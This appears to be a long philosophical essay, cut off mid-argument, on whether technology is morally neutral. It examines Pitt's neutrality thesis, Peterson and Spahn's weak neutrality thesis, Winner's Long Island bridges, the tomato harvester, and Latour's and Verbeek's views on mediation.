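# Is Technology Morally Neutral? Artefacts, Unintended Goals and Incomplete Moral Agents

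## What does it mean to call a technology morally neutral?

Whether technology is morally neutral is a central question in the philosophy of technology. Those who think it is neutral say that tools are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that only the people who make and use them do right or wrong. The best-known expression of this view is the slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, that "guns don't kill people, people kill people." Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* presents the slogan as a whole philosophy of technology, in which a gun is an innocent means, as useful for defending a life as for taking one, and all that matters is who uses it and for what.

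In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) collects examples of the same thought from outside the debate about guns. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, equally suited to building a house and crushing a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself, and pointed to GPS, which began as a system for launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Philosophers of technology mostly reject the view, according to Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, but it remains common among the general public and the people who develop technology.

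It is less clear what people mean when they use the slogan to deny that guns kill. They need not dispute that a gun is among the causes of a shooting. They might mean that the gun is not to blame for the death, that there is nothing bad about the gun itself, or that the gun did not make the death more likely. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A short ethics piece from Santa Clara University accepts the slogan but adds that guns can habituate people to killing, because owning one can change a person's emotions and habits until some acts come more easily. On that view, the gun makes the death more likely but is not to blame for it. The difference matters for the NRA's use of the slogan against gun control, since a law that restricts guns need not rest on blaming them.

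### The terms of the debate

An artefact is a thing that people made for a purpose, such as a knife. Computer programs count too, although Miller's definition mentions only material objects. An artefact's function is its purpose, so the function of a light switch is to turn lights on and off. People can also use an artefact for something other than its intended function. Heyndels gives the example of dynamite, which people have used to kill others, although on most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend it for that.

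"Technology" can also mean a whole system of equipment, organisations and the people who run them. Heyndels suspects that neutrality is much harder to defend in this wider sense, because a system that includes people also includes their values. The philosophical dispute is mostly about the narrower sense, in which technology means artefacts.

A person can be an artefact's designer, operator or user. The designer of a lift is the engineer who worked out how it would run, the operator is the building manager who puts it into operation and is in charge of it, and the user is the passenger who presses the button. One person may be all three, such as someone who carves a walking stick and walks with it.

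A moral value is something, such as honesty, that people can endorse as good and that bears on how they ought to act. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, describe a customer who wants a book she cannot afford, in a shop with no cameras and a distracted shopkeeper. If she values honesty, she will rank leaving without the book above stealing it. Heyndels insists that the value is honesty, the thing she endorses, and not her act of endorsing it. Joseph Pitt, the main defender of neutrality, instead defines a value as the endorsement, which makes it hard to see how an object could have one.

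Instrumental value is the worth a thing has as a means to something else. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, give the example of penicillin, which is worth having because it cures people. They defend a version of neutrality but accept that artefacts have instrumental value, so the dispute is not about whether tools are useful. It is also not about whether a knife can be a good knife, since that only means it cuts well, whatever its owner intends to cut.

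### Pitt's thesis

Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, explicitly defended the view in a 2014 chapter named after the gun slogan. Miller quotes his formulation: "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values." On this value-neutrality thesis, we can morally assess only people and what they do.

The thesis concerns only the values of the artefact, not those of the people behind it, and Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind. Some attacks on neutrality therefore do not apply to his position. A post on the sociology site The Society Pages (2012), for example, argues that technology is never neutral because political forces and value-driven decisions bring it into existence. Pitt can accept this account of how technology comes about and still deny that the finished object contains any value as a result.

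The thesis is also specifically about moral values. Swoboda and Lauwaert distinguish this narrow reading from a broad one, on which technology would have to be free of all stereotypes, ideologies and perspectives. Most people who use words such as "contain" to describe values in technology mean them figuratively. Swoboda and Lauwaert say critics of the thesis have to show that a design by itself gives good reason to expect its use to turn out in line with some value. Pitt takes the language more literally, and part of his case depends on that reading.

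Even the word "neutral" is open to challenge. Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, point out that in traditional ethics moral judgements apply only to agents and their acts. On that view, calling a gun morally neutral is as much a category mistake as calling it morally bad, like arguing over the colour of a prime number. Pitt's wording avoids this problem because it describes what artefacts lack, without placing them midway between good and bad.

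### Happening to be neutral and having to be

One might hold that all artefacts happen to be morally neutral, or that they must be. Every coin in a drawer may happen to be silver, for example, though nothing about the drawer requires it. Pitt holds the stronger view, that artefacts must be neutral. Heyndels quotes him as writing that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values", and most critics have read the thesis this way too.

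An artefact that carries a moral value refutes both claims if somebody has built it, but if it is only possible to build, it refutes only the claim that artefacts must be neutral.

In the most famous example in the literature, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the New York planner Robert Moses had the overpasses on Long Island's parkways built low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who travelled by bus. Later writers have disputed the story. Heyndels replies that the story need not be true, because a thesis about what artefacts cannot be is open to merely possible counterexamples. Swoboda and Lauwaert are likewise content to treat the bridges as a thought experiment. But a defender of neutrality can still answer that the racism belonged to the imagined planner and not to the bridges. To count against neutrality, even as a thought experiment, the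 example has to persuade readers that the racism belonged to the bridges as well.

A critic who rejects the claim that technology must be neutral can still accept that hammers and most other hand tools are neutral. Heyndels also describes a fallback position for defenders of neutrality, which is that artefacts may embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel each other out. He doubts that it makes sense to add up values in this way.

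### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that technology is not neutral may have any of these in mind:

- The influence claim: artefacts change what people do.
- The value claim: some artefacts carry moral values because of their design or properties, and not only because of one person's use of them.
- The goal claim: some artefacts pursue goals that are not their operators' goals.
- The agency claim: some artefacts are moral agents, that is, beings that can act rightly or wrongly and, on the standard view, can be held responsible for it.

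Writers easily slip from one of these claims to another. In three sentences, an essay published by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, moves from the claim that guns make a certain kind of killing more likely, to the claim that autonomous weapons can kill by themselves, to the claim that technology embodies values. A reader could accept the first claim without accepting the other two.

Klenk (2020) writes in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* that artefacts make certain actions more likely, given the circumstances. Peterson and Spahn argue that artefacts can also change the moral evaluation of an action. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, once with an atomic bomb inside and once with nothing inside. His movement and intention are the same both times, but ten million people die in the first case and nobody is hurt in the second. They conclude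 that this effect on moral evaluation is enough to refute what they call the strong neutrality thesis. They then defend a weak neutrality thesis, on which artefacts can change how an action should be judged but are never moral agents and never responsible.

So the influence claim is compatible with Pitt's sentence, while the value claim contradicts it. The agency claim contradicts the accompanying idea that only people and their actions are good or bad. The goal claim bears on the thesis less directly, since a goal need not be a moral value. But Pitt ties values to making decisions, which explains why he thinks bridges have none, since a bridge makes no decisions. Swoboda and Lauwaert answer that this reasoning does not apply to a machine that selects among options in pursuit of a goal.

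### A knife, a speed bump and a chess program

A knife makes some actions easier, which is enough for the influence claim to be true of it. It does not follow that the knife carries a moral value. In Miller's example, one person uses it to murder an innocent and another uses it to peel an orange for somebody who is starving. The knife's function is to cut, and the good or harm people do by cutting is separate from that function. Miller reports that the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes contrast the knife with a sea dike, whose function is to protect against flooding. They argue that this function can hardly be distinguished from the value of safety. One can therefore accept the value claim because of dikes and still deny that it holds for knives.

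A speed bump slows drivers down, and someone persuaded by the dike example may say that it also carries the value of safety. But it does not pursue a goal. It jolts ambulances as much as joyriders, and it stays where it is if drivers learn to swerve round it. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, thinks it is false to say that a car slowed down because the speed bump intended it to. The designers and traffic controllers intended the car to slow down, and they used the bump to achieve this. For the speed bump, the influence claim holds and the value claim may hold, but the claims about goals and agency do not.

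Talk of goals is harder to dismiss with a chess program. A goal-directed system selects behaviour that tends to bring about some outcome and adjusts when conditions change. A chess program does this by answering each of its opponent's moves with the one it rates most likely to win. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe how designers produce such systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts repeatedly, receives a number that measures how desirable each result is, and comes to favour the actions that raise the number. Systems trained this way play chess and Go better than people do.

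A chess program's goal is usually also its operator's. But suppose a father runs the program at full strength, hoping his daughter will come to enjoy chess, and it beats her in a dozen moves every evening. The program works towards winning, but he intended for her to like the game. This is a small case of goal divergence, in which a system works towards something other than what its operator intended. Whether "goal" is more than a convenient word here is a separate question.

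Someone can take the word at face value without thinking that the program has wronged the girl. On the standard conception, as Brey describes it, a moral agent can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected by others to keep to moral standards, and is responsible for what it does. A program that compares chess positions does not take right and wrong into account, and it would be odd to blame it for the girl's bad evenings. Winning at chess is not a moral value either. One can accept the goal claim for this program and reject the value claim, so the four claims do not form a series in which each depends on the one before.

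Whether a writer calls technology neutral is a poor guide to which of the claims the writer holds. Brey calls it a fallacy to think that artefacts are morally neutral, while Peterson and Spahn call them neutral tools. Yet all three accept that artefacts influence conduct and its results, and deny that bridges and bombs are moral agents. They disagree because Peterson and Spahn think only actions can be judged morally, while Brey would also judge whole arrangements of people and things, such as a camera system together with its operators and the rules they follow.

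None of the four claims implies moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong. After Pitt's case for neutrality, the section on passive objects tests the influence claim, and the section on embodied value tests the value claim. The next two sections cover the goal claim, first discussing what a goal is and then looking at experiments and incidents. The sections on incomplete moral agents and responsibility cover agency.

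## What is the strongest case for neutrality?

Pitt's arguments for neutrality do not all support the same conclusion. His headline claim is that artefacts contain no values. He also defends a weaker claim, that artefacts may contain human values, but so many that pointing this out tells us nothing significant. Third, he argues that we do not know whether artefacts contain values, because we do not know what a value would look like. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, quote him as saying that he has "more seriously" been defending the claim about too many values. A critic who refutes the headline claim may therefore leave much of his case unanswered.

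### Only people endorse things

Pitt's definition of a value gives him a short argument:

1. A value is an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act.
2. Only people endorse states of affairs and act from motives.
3. Therefore artefacts have no values.

Pitt calls his definition pragmatist because endorsing a goal means acting to bring it about. Someone who praises clean rivers but would never act to protect them does not value them in his sense. The definition also explains why the story of Robert Moses's low overpasses does not persuade him that technology has values. He is willing to suppose that Moses wanted to keep Black New Yorkers off the Long Island beaches, but he attributes that goal to Moses and not to the overpasses, which have no minds.

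Pitt acknowledged that he would "win by default" if he simply asserted that artefacts are not the sort of thing that can have values. Miller thinks Pitt's definition of value has much the same effect, as do Costa and Andrade. If a value is something that moves people to act, it must be a mental state, so the definition rules out values in bridges from the start. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can embody one. His definition also allows for values that move nobody to act. He says, for example, that he may value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to practise it. Heyndels answers on Pitt's behalf that there could be two sorts of value, one that motivates people and one that they only appreciate.

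Heyndels's distinction between a value and the act of endorsing it is a stronger objection to this argument. A dike cannot endorse safety, but it may still embody it, just as a book can contain a theory without holding opinions. Costa and Andrade likewise say that embodying a value need not be the same as having one, even if only human beings can have values. The argument therefore shows only that artefacts do not hold values as people do, and few critics of neutrality have claimed that they do.

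Costa and Andrade also object that the definition assumes what it should explain, since to prefer a state of affairs is already to value it. Pitt could reply that preferring is an ordinary psychological fact, and that the definition is meant to explain values in terms of such facts. He would find it harder to say what makes a value moral. If a value is moral whenever the person endorsing it thinks it is, then a planner who sincerely believes in segregation has a moral value. Pitt tries to avoid this by holding that a moral theory should guide people towards a good life. But on his own definition, adopting such a theory is just another endorsement. And if the theory tells people what they ought to prefer, then values are more than what people prefer.

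### Looking for the value in the bridge

Pitt also argues that nobody could find a value by examining an artefact. Heyndels sets the argument out like this:

1. An artefact embodies a moral value only if it is possible to identify that value empirically from the artefact.
2. It is not possible to identify moral values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts do not embody moral values.

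For premise 2, Pitt imagines someone pointing to the double-headed arrow that marks the clearance on an engineer's drawing of one of the overpasses, and saying that Moses's racism is there. Pitt answers that the arrow gives a distance, and that the drawing contains many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed. He sees no principled way to treat one number as a human value and the rest as engineering. He doesn't find values in the finished road either, where he sees only bricks, stones and pavement. He asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

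A critic might borrow the philosopher G. E. Moore's idea that goodness is real but no natural property explains it. That would be why measuring the bridge does not reveal its value. Pitt replies that the critic still cannot say where in the bridge the value is, so talk of values in bridges remains a figure of speech. Besides, a value that belonged to the bridge itself would be a new, technological kind of value, not Moses's, and someone would have to explain what that is.

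But Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that most critics never meant such language literally. Justice normally concerns relations between people, and nobody thinks it is located in the concrete, so failing to see it there is no evidence against what the critics mean. This is right, but Pitt already suspected that talk of embodied values was a figure of speech. His critics still have to say in plain terms what it means, as Swoboda and Lauwaert do with their test of what a design gives reason to expect.

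Miller rejects premise 1 because a value might be present in an artefact even if some people cannot detect it. A blind woman may collect memorabilia of great archers and still be unable to recognise a good archer. Embedded values can even work better when people overlook them. Benches with high bars between the seats keep homeless people from lying down, and passers-by may never notice this effect.

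Heyndels finds these cases unconvincing. The blind woman could judge an archer by how he talks about the sport, or by how long he takes to shoot. An expert may also find what most people overlook. For example, a programmer could tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, even though somebody who cannot program could not. To refute premise 1, Miller would need an artefact containing a value that nobody could identify, and he offers none. Heyndels does not defend premise 1 himself, since Pitt never explains who has to be able to identify the value. He thinks premise 2 is the better target.

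Miller attacks premise 2 as well. He mentions a computer-game environment for teaching girls to program, whose design documents list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values, and a "danger" sign, which he thinks plainly expresses the value of safety. Heyndels thinks a defender of neutrality can easily reply that the sign's metal would be the same whatever word was painted on it, and that the message exists only for the people who read it.

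Heyndels's own objection is that Pitt describes the bridge only physically, by its bricks, height and weight, and so leaves out what it is for. People make artefacts to do a job, which is why a car, unlike a boulder, can malfunction. Pitt's questions would therefore rule out functions along with values. The function of a light switch has no colour or weight either, but nobody concludes that light switches have no function. People discover functions in other ways, for instance when historians search the records to find out what a planner wanted his bridges to do.

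This reply shows that Pitt's test is too strict, but not that any artefact embodies a value. Pitt could accept that overpasses have functions but argue that these come from the designers' intentions, so the values belong to the designers. Heyndels also admits that his argument may not refute a philosopher determined to reduce functions to physics, though he thinks that philosopher would still have to explain how the reduction would work.

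Costa and Andrade doubt that Pitt would accept Heyndels's reply, so they offer another. They accuse Pitt of confusing two ideas: that values are natural features of the world, as weight is, and that moral statements can be true or false. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that the world contains no moral properties, but that moral statements are still the kind of thing that can be true or false. His view gives critics of neutrality little support, because he concluded that such statements are false. But Costa and Andrade also mention constructivists, who think that moral truths depend on minds but are still truths. If constructivists are right, it could be true that an overpass is unjust, even though nobody can find injustice among the bricks. Costa and Andrade think that an artefact's goal or function can make such a statement true.

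### Whose values are they?

The argument that Pitt says he takes most seriously begins by granting that values go into the making of things:

1. Many people make an artefact, and they make many decisions along the way.
2. Every decision reflects values.
3. So if an artefact embodied its makers' values, it would embody a great many, and some of them might conflict.
4. It would be arbitrary to single out one of these as the artefact's own value.
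5. Therefore it says nothing significant to claim that an artefact embodies a value.

Pitt makes the same point about the people who use artefacts. The president of his university may value its football stadium for the prestige a winning team brings, and the players may value it as a step towards a professional career. Others may think such a stadium has no place at a university. An F-16 fighter jet is a weapon, but people also admire its speed and design. Pitt asks which of these values the stadium or the jet is supposed to embody.

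This argument cannot show that artefacts contain no values, because an artefact with many values still has values. Costa and Andrade also reject premise 4. They say that Pitt confuses people's reasons for making or using a thing with its function. A bricklayer may help build a prison only for the wages, but earning wages is not what the prison is for. A chair's function is still to be sat on, even when someone throws it at an enemy or pulls it out to seduce a dinner companion. Their most forceful example is the gas chambers of the Nazi death camps. The people who built them may have had various motives, but the chambers had one function, to kill prisoners efficiently.

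Function also provides the principled distinction that Pitt could not find in the engineer's drawing. If the story about Moses is true, the clearance matters because it keeps the buses out, which the depth of the roadbed does not do. The stadium is a better example for Pitt, because its function is to hold football matches, and holding football matches is not a moral value. His argument therefore looks sound for artefacts whose function is morally indifferent, but it is much weaker for a gas chamber, where people condemn the function itself.

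Miller answers the question "whose values?" by comparing values with money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share a belief that it is, but this is more than a matter of opinion, since it remains one even if a few people disagree. In the same way, Miller argues, a cross in a church can embody religious values that depend on people without being just one person's values. The comparison helps less with the stadium, because people do not share a belief about what it stands for.

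Costa and Andrade also object that Pitt treats values as if they were the whole of morality, when people also judge means and consequences. Their example is facial recognition software that worked better on white people than on Black and Hispanic people. In a 2023 essay, Pitt traced this bias to the programmers. Costa and Andrade reply that the programmers may have had no bias, and that the software could still be unfair. If so, nobody endorsed the unfairness, and Pitt cannot locate it in anyone's values. He could still call it a bad effect rather than a value, and blame the programmers for poor testing. That would save his thesis, but it would also show that the thesis is compatible with much moral criticism of technology.

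Pitt's remaining argument is about his opponents' motives. He suspects them of wanting to shift the blame for their own conduct onto their tools, or of having an ideological grudge against things like money and nuclear power plants. He calls such ideological arguments "little more than conspiracy theory run amok". Even if he were right about his opponents, it would not follow that artefacts are neutral. Costa and Andrade doubt that he is right, since no court would accept the plea that a machine gun made the defendant do it. Heyndels sees the opposite danger, that developers will call technology neutral to escape responsibility for its effects. Peterson and Spahn share Pitt's worry that talk of moral artefacts could distract from human responsibility, but they call this a purely pragmatic remark, not an argument that their opponents' position is incoherent.

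### The strong and weak neutrality theses

Peterson and Spahn's defence of neutrality does not depend on a definition of value. They state it in terms of these conditions:

- (i) Artefacts are never moral agents.
- (ii) Artefacts are never morally responsible for their effects.
- (iii) Artefacts never affect the moral evaluation of an action.
- (iv) Actions, unlike sets of actions, are right or wrong, or good or bad.

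The strong neutrality thesis consists of (i), (ii) and (iii). The weak neutrality thesis keeps (i) and (ii), rejects (iii) and adds (iv). The addition is meant to separate the weak thesis from the philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers' view that artefacts can make a whole set of available actions morally better or worse.

Peterson and Spahn argue against (iii) with the case of a terrorist who presses the button on his suitcase with the same intention whether or not there is an atomic bomb inside. If there is a bomb, pressing the button is wrong and not pressing it is right, but they say that it does not matter morally whether he presses it if there is no bomb. Since only the bomb is different, it must explain why the verdicts differ, so (iii) is false.

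The example does not count against (i) or (ii). The bomb does not decide to explode, and nobody would hold it responsible for the deaths. A thing can change how we should judge someone's action without doing anything right or wrong itself. It is worse to push a man who cannot swim into a deep river than into a shallow one, but the river is not to blame. The example does not refute Pitt either, because he can deny that artefacts contain values and still agree that pressing a button is worse when a bomb is attached to it.

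Someone who judges actions by intentions alone can resist the argument, because the terrorist's intention never changes. Peterson and Spahn reply that almost no moral philosopher thinks consequences are entirely irrelevant. But even people who care about consequences may find it odd to say that pressing the button on the empty suitcase does not matter, since the man is trying to commit mass murder. They might say that he acts wrongly both times, but that setting off the real bomb is worse.

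That would be enough to refute (iii), but Peterson and Spahn cannot easily say it. In their criticism of Illies and Meijers, they deny that it makes sense to call an action in one situation better than an action in another. They recognise that the suitcase example might seem to break this rule, so they restate the weak thesis in terms of generic actions, or kinds of action. Pressing the button with the bomb there and pressing it without are instances of the same generic action, and Peterson and Spahn say that artefacts can affect how we evaluate that action. This allows them to call one instance wrong and the other not wrong, but it does not obviously allow them to call one worse than the other. The simplest remedy would be to allow comparisons between actions across situations, which is consistent with (iv), since two actions are not two sets of actions.

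### Is the weak thesis still a form of neutrality?

Peterson and Spahn defend the weak thesis but accept the influence claim. They agree with Illies and Meijers that artefacts have immense effects on society, including serious consequences that their designers did not intend. Their examples include mobile phones and nuclear weapons. They also reject (iii), so they accept that an artefact can make the difference between a harmless act and an atrocity. Their position therefore doesn't support the view that technology is neutral because it does not matter which tools people have.

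Defenders of neutrality still deny that artefacts have any moral standing of their own. They say a wall, for example, cannot be morally good. Their main reason is simplicity, since a theory assumes less if only actions have moral properties. But simplicity is a weak reason if the simpler theory leaves out things that people do judge. Costa and Andrade point out that moral philosophers have also judged motives, goals and characters. If a person's character can be good, actions are not the only things with moral properties, and defenders of neutrality need a further argument to exclude artefacts.

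Technology can still be called "neutral" in the sense that the weather is. A storm can make it reckless to put to sea, so it affects how we should judge a captain's decision, but nobody thinks storms are moral agents. Peterson and Spahn remark that storms and new volcanic islands change a sailor's options at least as much as new boats do. Neutrality in this sense is very plausible for bridges and bombs. But calling technology neutral in this sense mostly means denying that artefacts are moral agents, and many people who say technology is not neutral have never believed that bridges are agents.

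### What if an artefact chooses?

The premise that only people endorse things and act from motives is easy to accept because bridges, stadiums and bombs do not choose anything. But it is a claim about what exists, separate from Pitt's definition of a value, and a new kind of artefact could make it false. Costa and Andrade accept only that, on the face of it, human beings alone have the mental states that intentional action requires.

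Pitt dismisses the overpasses by saying that they make no decisions. As Swoboda and Lauwaert observe, he cannot dismiss an artefact that selects among options in the same way. He could say that a machine that ranks its options does not endorse any of them, and that it has no motives even when it acts on the ranking. Or he could accept that such a machine has values, and those values might be its own rather than its designer's. His definition ties values to choosing, but it does not specify how much a machine would have to do before its choosing counted as endorsement.

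## How can a passive object change what people do?

Most artefacts don't make choices, but a bridge or a fishing net can still change what people do by blocking them or by making something easier. Both sides in the dispute about neutrality can accept this. They disagree about how much it matters morally, and about whether it distinguishes designed objects from a mountain or a storm.

### The bridges on the way to Jones Beach

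*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986; first published 1980) argues that a design can settle a question that people would otherwise have to settle through politics. Suppose a town is divided over who may use its beach. The council could ban outsiders, and opponents could campaign to repeal the ban. But if the council puts bridges too low for buses over the only road to the beach, people without cars will stay away, and opponents will have no ban to repeal. Winner believed that Robert Moses had done something like this with about two hundred overpasses on Long Island.

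He took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges traces Caro's evidence to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled that he noticed how low one bridge looked, bought a yardstick and measured the next one at eleven feet at the kerb. Joerges knows of no earlier source for Moses's intention.

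He also doubts that the bridges kept anyone away. American parkways excluded commercial vehicles, including buses, so Moses could hardly have let buses onto his. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, so Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by many routes. Jones Beach stayed white for other reasons. Moses himself wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead.

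More recent evidence supports Shapiro. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University who had long doubted the story, compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time. History News Network reports that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. In *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, Braverman (2017) concludes from Campanella's work that Caro was probably right.

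Caro may well have been right about what Moses wanted, but the influence claim is about effects, and the measurements do not show that the bridges changed who went to the beach. Campanella accepts that the parkways were closed to buses anyway, and thinks the reason was aesthetic, not racial. If a rule already kept buses off, the bridges could make a difference only if somebody later lifted it. They would have mattered a good deal then, because repealing a rule is much quicker than raising two hundred bridges.

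Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, call the story an urban legend and doubt that anyone will ever establish what Moses intended. Joerges replies in *Scams cannot be busted* (1999) that he never claimed to have the definitive version. His more general objection to Winner is that an artefact's power comes from the people who have the authority to speak for it and decide who may use it, and hardly ever from its shape.

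This correction is useful because a bridge can't keep out buses that are already banned from the road. But it goes too far if it means that an object's shape hardly matters. Joerges himself remarks that anyone who disputes that a wall keeps people out will come away with a bleeding head. A wall's owner decides who gets a key to the gate, but the wall also stops people who would ignore a notice telling them to keep out.

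### The tomato harvester

Winner's other main example is a tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. He reports that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although tomato production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The example does not depend on anyone's motives, since Winner does not think that anybody plotted against the small growers or the pickers. In such cases, he says, the "technological deck" favours some people long before anyone uses the machine.

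Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, explains how this could happen. The harvester is worth buying only for a farmer who grows a great many tomatoes. Large farms buy it, their costs fall, and they can sell for less, which lowers the market price. A small farmer still picks at the same speed, but now she has to pick more tomatoes to earn a hundred dollars. The machine has made her work less worthwhile even though it is never used on her farm.

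The harvester helped cause the ruin of small farmers, even though its effects depended on social conditions. They might have been quite different if the small farmers had bought a harvester together, or if the state had fixed the price of tomatoes. One might therefore object that the market ruined the farmers, not the machine. Steve Woolgar made a similar complaint about Winner before the exchange over the bridges, calling it highly problematic to credit an effect to technology itself when social factors are also at work. But we say that striking a match caused a fire, even though the match also needed oxygen to light. The objection shows only that the harvester would not have ruined small farmers everywhere.

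### A person with a gun

The French sociologist Bruno Latour held that the person and the gun do the shooting together, and so he rejected both sides of the argument about guns. He thought that together they may have a goal that the person did not have before. For example, a man who only meant to hurt somebody may want to kill once he is holding a gun.

Latour thought the same about much humbler things. Joerges summarises his view as saying that things have power only through their connections with other things and people. Latour's example is an automatic door-closer, which discriminates against the very small, the very old and furniture removers with their arms full. It would also discriminate against a millionaire carrying boxes. The door's effect depends on who comes to it and what they are carrying, so one could not discover it by looking at the door alone.

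Latour is right that people with tools can do things neither could do alone, and he may be right that holding a gun changes what some people want, which psychologists could test. But it does not follow that the gun is part of an agent. A woman on a ladder can reach a roof she could not reach from the ground, and nobody thinks the ladder reached it too. Peterson and Spahn point out that nobody blames the bomb for the suicide attack on the Moscow metro in March 2010, though a few people might assign some blame to Alfred Nobel.

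Latour could answer that he used "act" for anything that makes a difference to what happens, without implying blame. Guns act in that sense, but so do ladders and icy pavements, and his view becomes a vivid way of stating the claim that objects influence what people do.

### What an ultrasound scan changes

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies also shape how people see the world, and that this shapes their choices. He calls this mediation. A thermal camera, for example, shows the heat escaping from a house but hides the colour of its front door. His best-known example is obstetric ultrasound. According to Peterson and Spahn, he says that a scan makes the foetus visible and also represents it as a potential patient and as a person with moral status.

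A prenatal scan can affect what people decide. A couple who learn from one that the foetus may have a serious condition have to choose what to do about it, a choice their grandparents did not face. If they would rather not know, they have to decide against having the scan. They get no recommendation from the machine, but they cannot go back to a time when nobody had this choice.

Verbeek draws a much stronger conclusion, that moral agency is distributed over humans and artefacts. Peterson and Spahn reject all three premises they find for it in his work: that technologies "actively co-shape" people's being in the world, that humans and technologies no longer exist separately, and that technologies have intentionality.

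"Is Technology Morally Neutral?" argues that artefacts affect us but are passive. Revolving doors, for example, were meant to keep out the wind, but they also kept out people in wheelchairs. The active party was whoever decided to make or sell the doors.

Taken literally, the second premise is false, since a solar-powered satellite would still exist for decades if everybody died tomorrow. Verbeek may mean that ultrasound changes what a foetus is, but Peterson and Spahn answer that it can at most change what people believe about a foetus. Many people's moral opinions also depend on what the Pope says, yet those people and the Pope still exist separately.

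To support the third premise, Verbeek borrows an example from the philosopher Don Ihde. A fountain pen is slow, so it encourages a writer to think a sentence through, whereas a word processor encourages her to write quickly and revise. Verbeek says that such tools have an intentionality, "a trajectory that promotes a specific kind of use". Peterson and Spahn reply that a man-made path through an Alpine valley also leads walkers one way rather than another, but that it would be a mistake to say the path intends anything.

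Verbeek's defenders could object that this misreads him. In phenomenology, the tradition he draws on, "intentionality" means that experience is directed towards something, not that someone has intentions. In an earlier book he says that things have no intentions and are not responsible for what they do. But if "intentionality" means only that a thing directs people's attention or movements, then the path has it as well as the pen, and having it is no reason to call either a moral agent.

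Peterson and Spahn mention a weaker reading of the ultrasound example, on which the scan affects only which aspects of reality count as relevant. They set it aside because it could not show that humans and technologies have no separate existence. They are right about that, but the weaker reading is enough to support the claim that technologies influence what people do. If the scan alerts parents to a risk they would never otherwise have known about, it may change what they do, whatever a foetus really is.

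### Options that nobody takes

Illies and Meijers describe the influence of artefacts using the idea of an action scheme, the set of possible actions, each more or less attractive, that an agent or group has in a given situation. Artefacts can add actions to the set and make existing ones more or less attractive. For example, before mobile phones, a traveller in a remote place could have no duty to ring her mother that evening, because she was not able to. Now that mobile phones have made the call possible, perhaps she does have that duty.

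Illies and Meijers take a more modest view than Verbeek. They call artefacts morally relevant but never responsible, but they think we can judge people's options as well as their actions. They suggest that a situation might be better, other things being equal, if people have more options, and that one situation is morally better than another if it lets people do something good that they cannot do in the other.

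Peterson and Spahn think that both principles have absurd consequences. Suppose the Nazis had invented a second poison gas, slightly more painful than the one they used in the death camps. They would have had more options, but nobody would say that this made things better. Now suppose instead that the second gas was much less harmful, but they never used it. The second principle implies that this situation would have been better than the real one, even though the Nazis would have killed the same people in the same way. Peterson and Spahn also argue that inventing a source of safe, clean and abundant energy would not make the world better if we somehow knew that nobody would ever use it.

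The first example is a little unfair, since other things are hardly equal when the extra option is a worse way of killing people. The second is much harder to answer. Illies and Meijers could say that we have a second-order responsibility to make good options available, on top of our ordinary responsibility to choose well. But as Peterson and Spahn point out, making an option available is itself an action, so this responsibility is an ordinary one too.

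Unused options can still matter, however. Peterson and Spahn say that the milder gas, left unused, would either have made things worse or have made no moral difference. In the first case, an unused option would matter. They also note that, for a consequentialist, an action is right only if its consequences are at least as good as those of every alternative. On that definition, adding an alternative can make an action wrong even if nobody takes the alternative. For example, amputating an infected leg may have been right in 1900, but it is wrong today if the surgeon has a drug that would save the leg.

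So the argument refutes the idea that good options improve a situation merely by being there, but it does not show that artefacts matter morally only when people use them. The surgeon's case even fits the weak neutrality thesis, which allows artefacts to affect how we should judge an action.

### Cheaper fishing

Action schemes describe the options people have, but not which ones they will take, which Morrow tries to predict with simple economics. He treats an invention as lowering the cost of reaching some goal, and counts time, effort and emotional strain as costs along with money. In his example, Iris loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. She would enjoy a Broadway show more than one at her local theatre, but not enough to spend six hours travelling. Then a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, and she starts going to Broadway. Her tastes haven't changed, and nobody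 has forced or manipulated her.

Morrow uses this model to argue against a version of neutrality that differs from Pitt's. In this version, an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences about it or decent people use it in ignorance. (He adds a matching claim about good consequences.) A preference is vicious if a person deserves condemnation just for having it, such as a wish to see an innocent person hurt. The Nazi gas chambers don't refute this version of neutrality, because nobody without vicious preferences would have built or used them. To refute it, Morrow needs a case in which decent people know what they are doing and still do harm because of a new tool.

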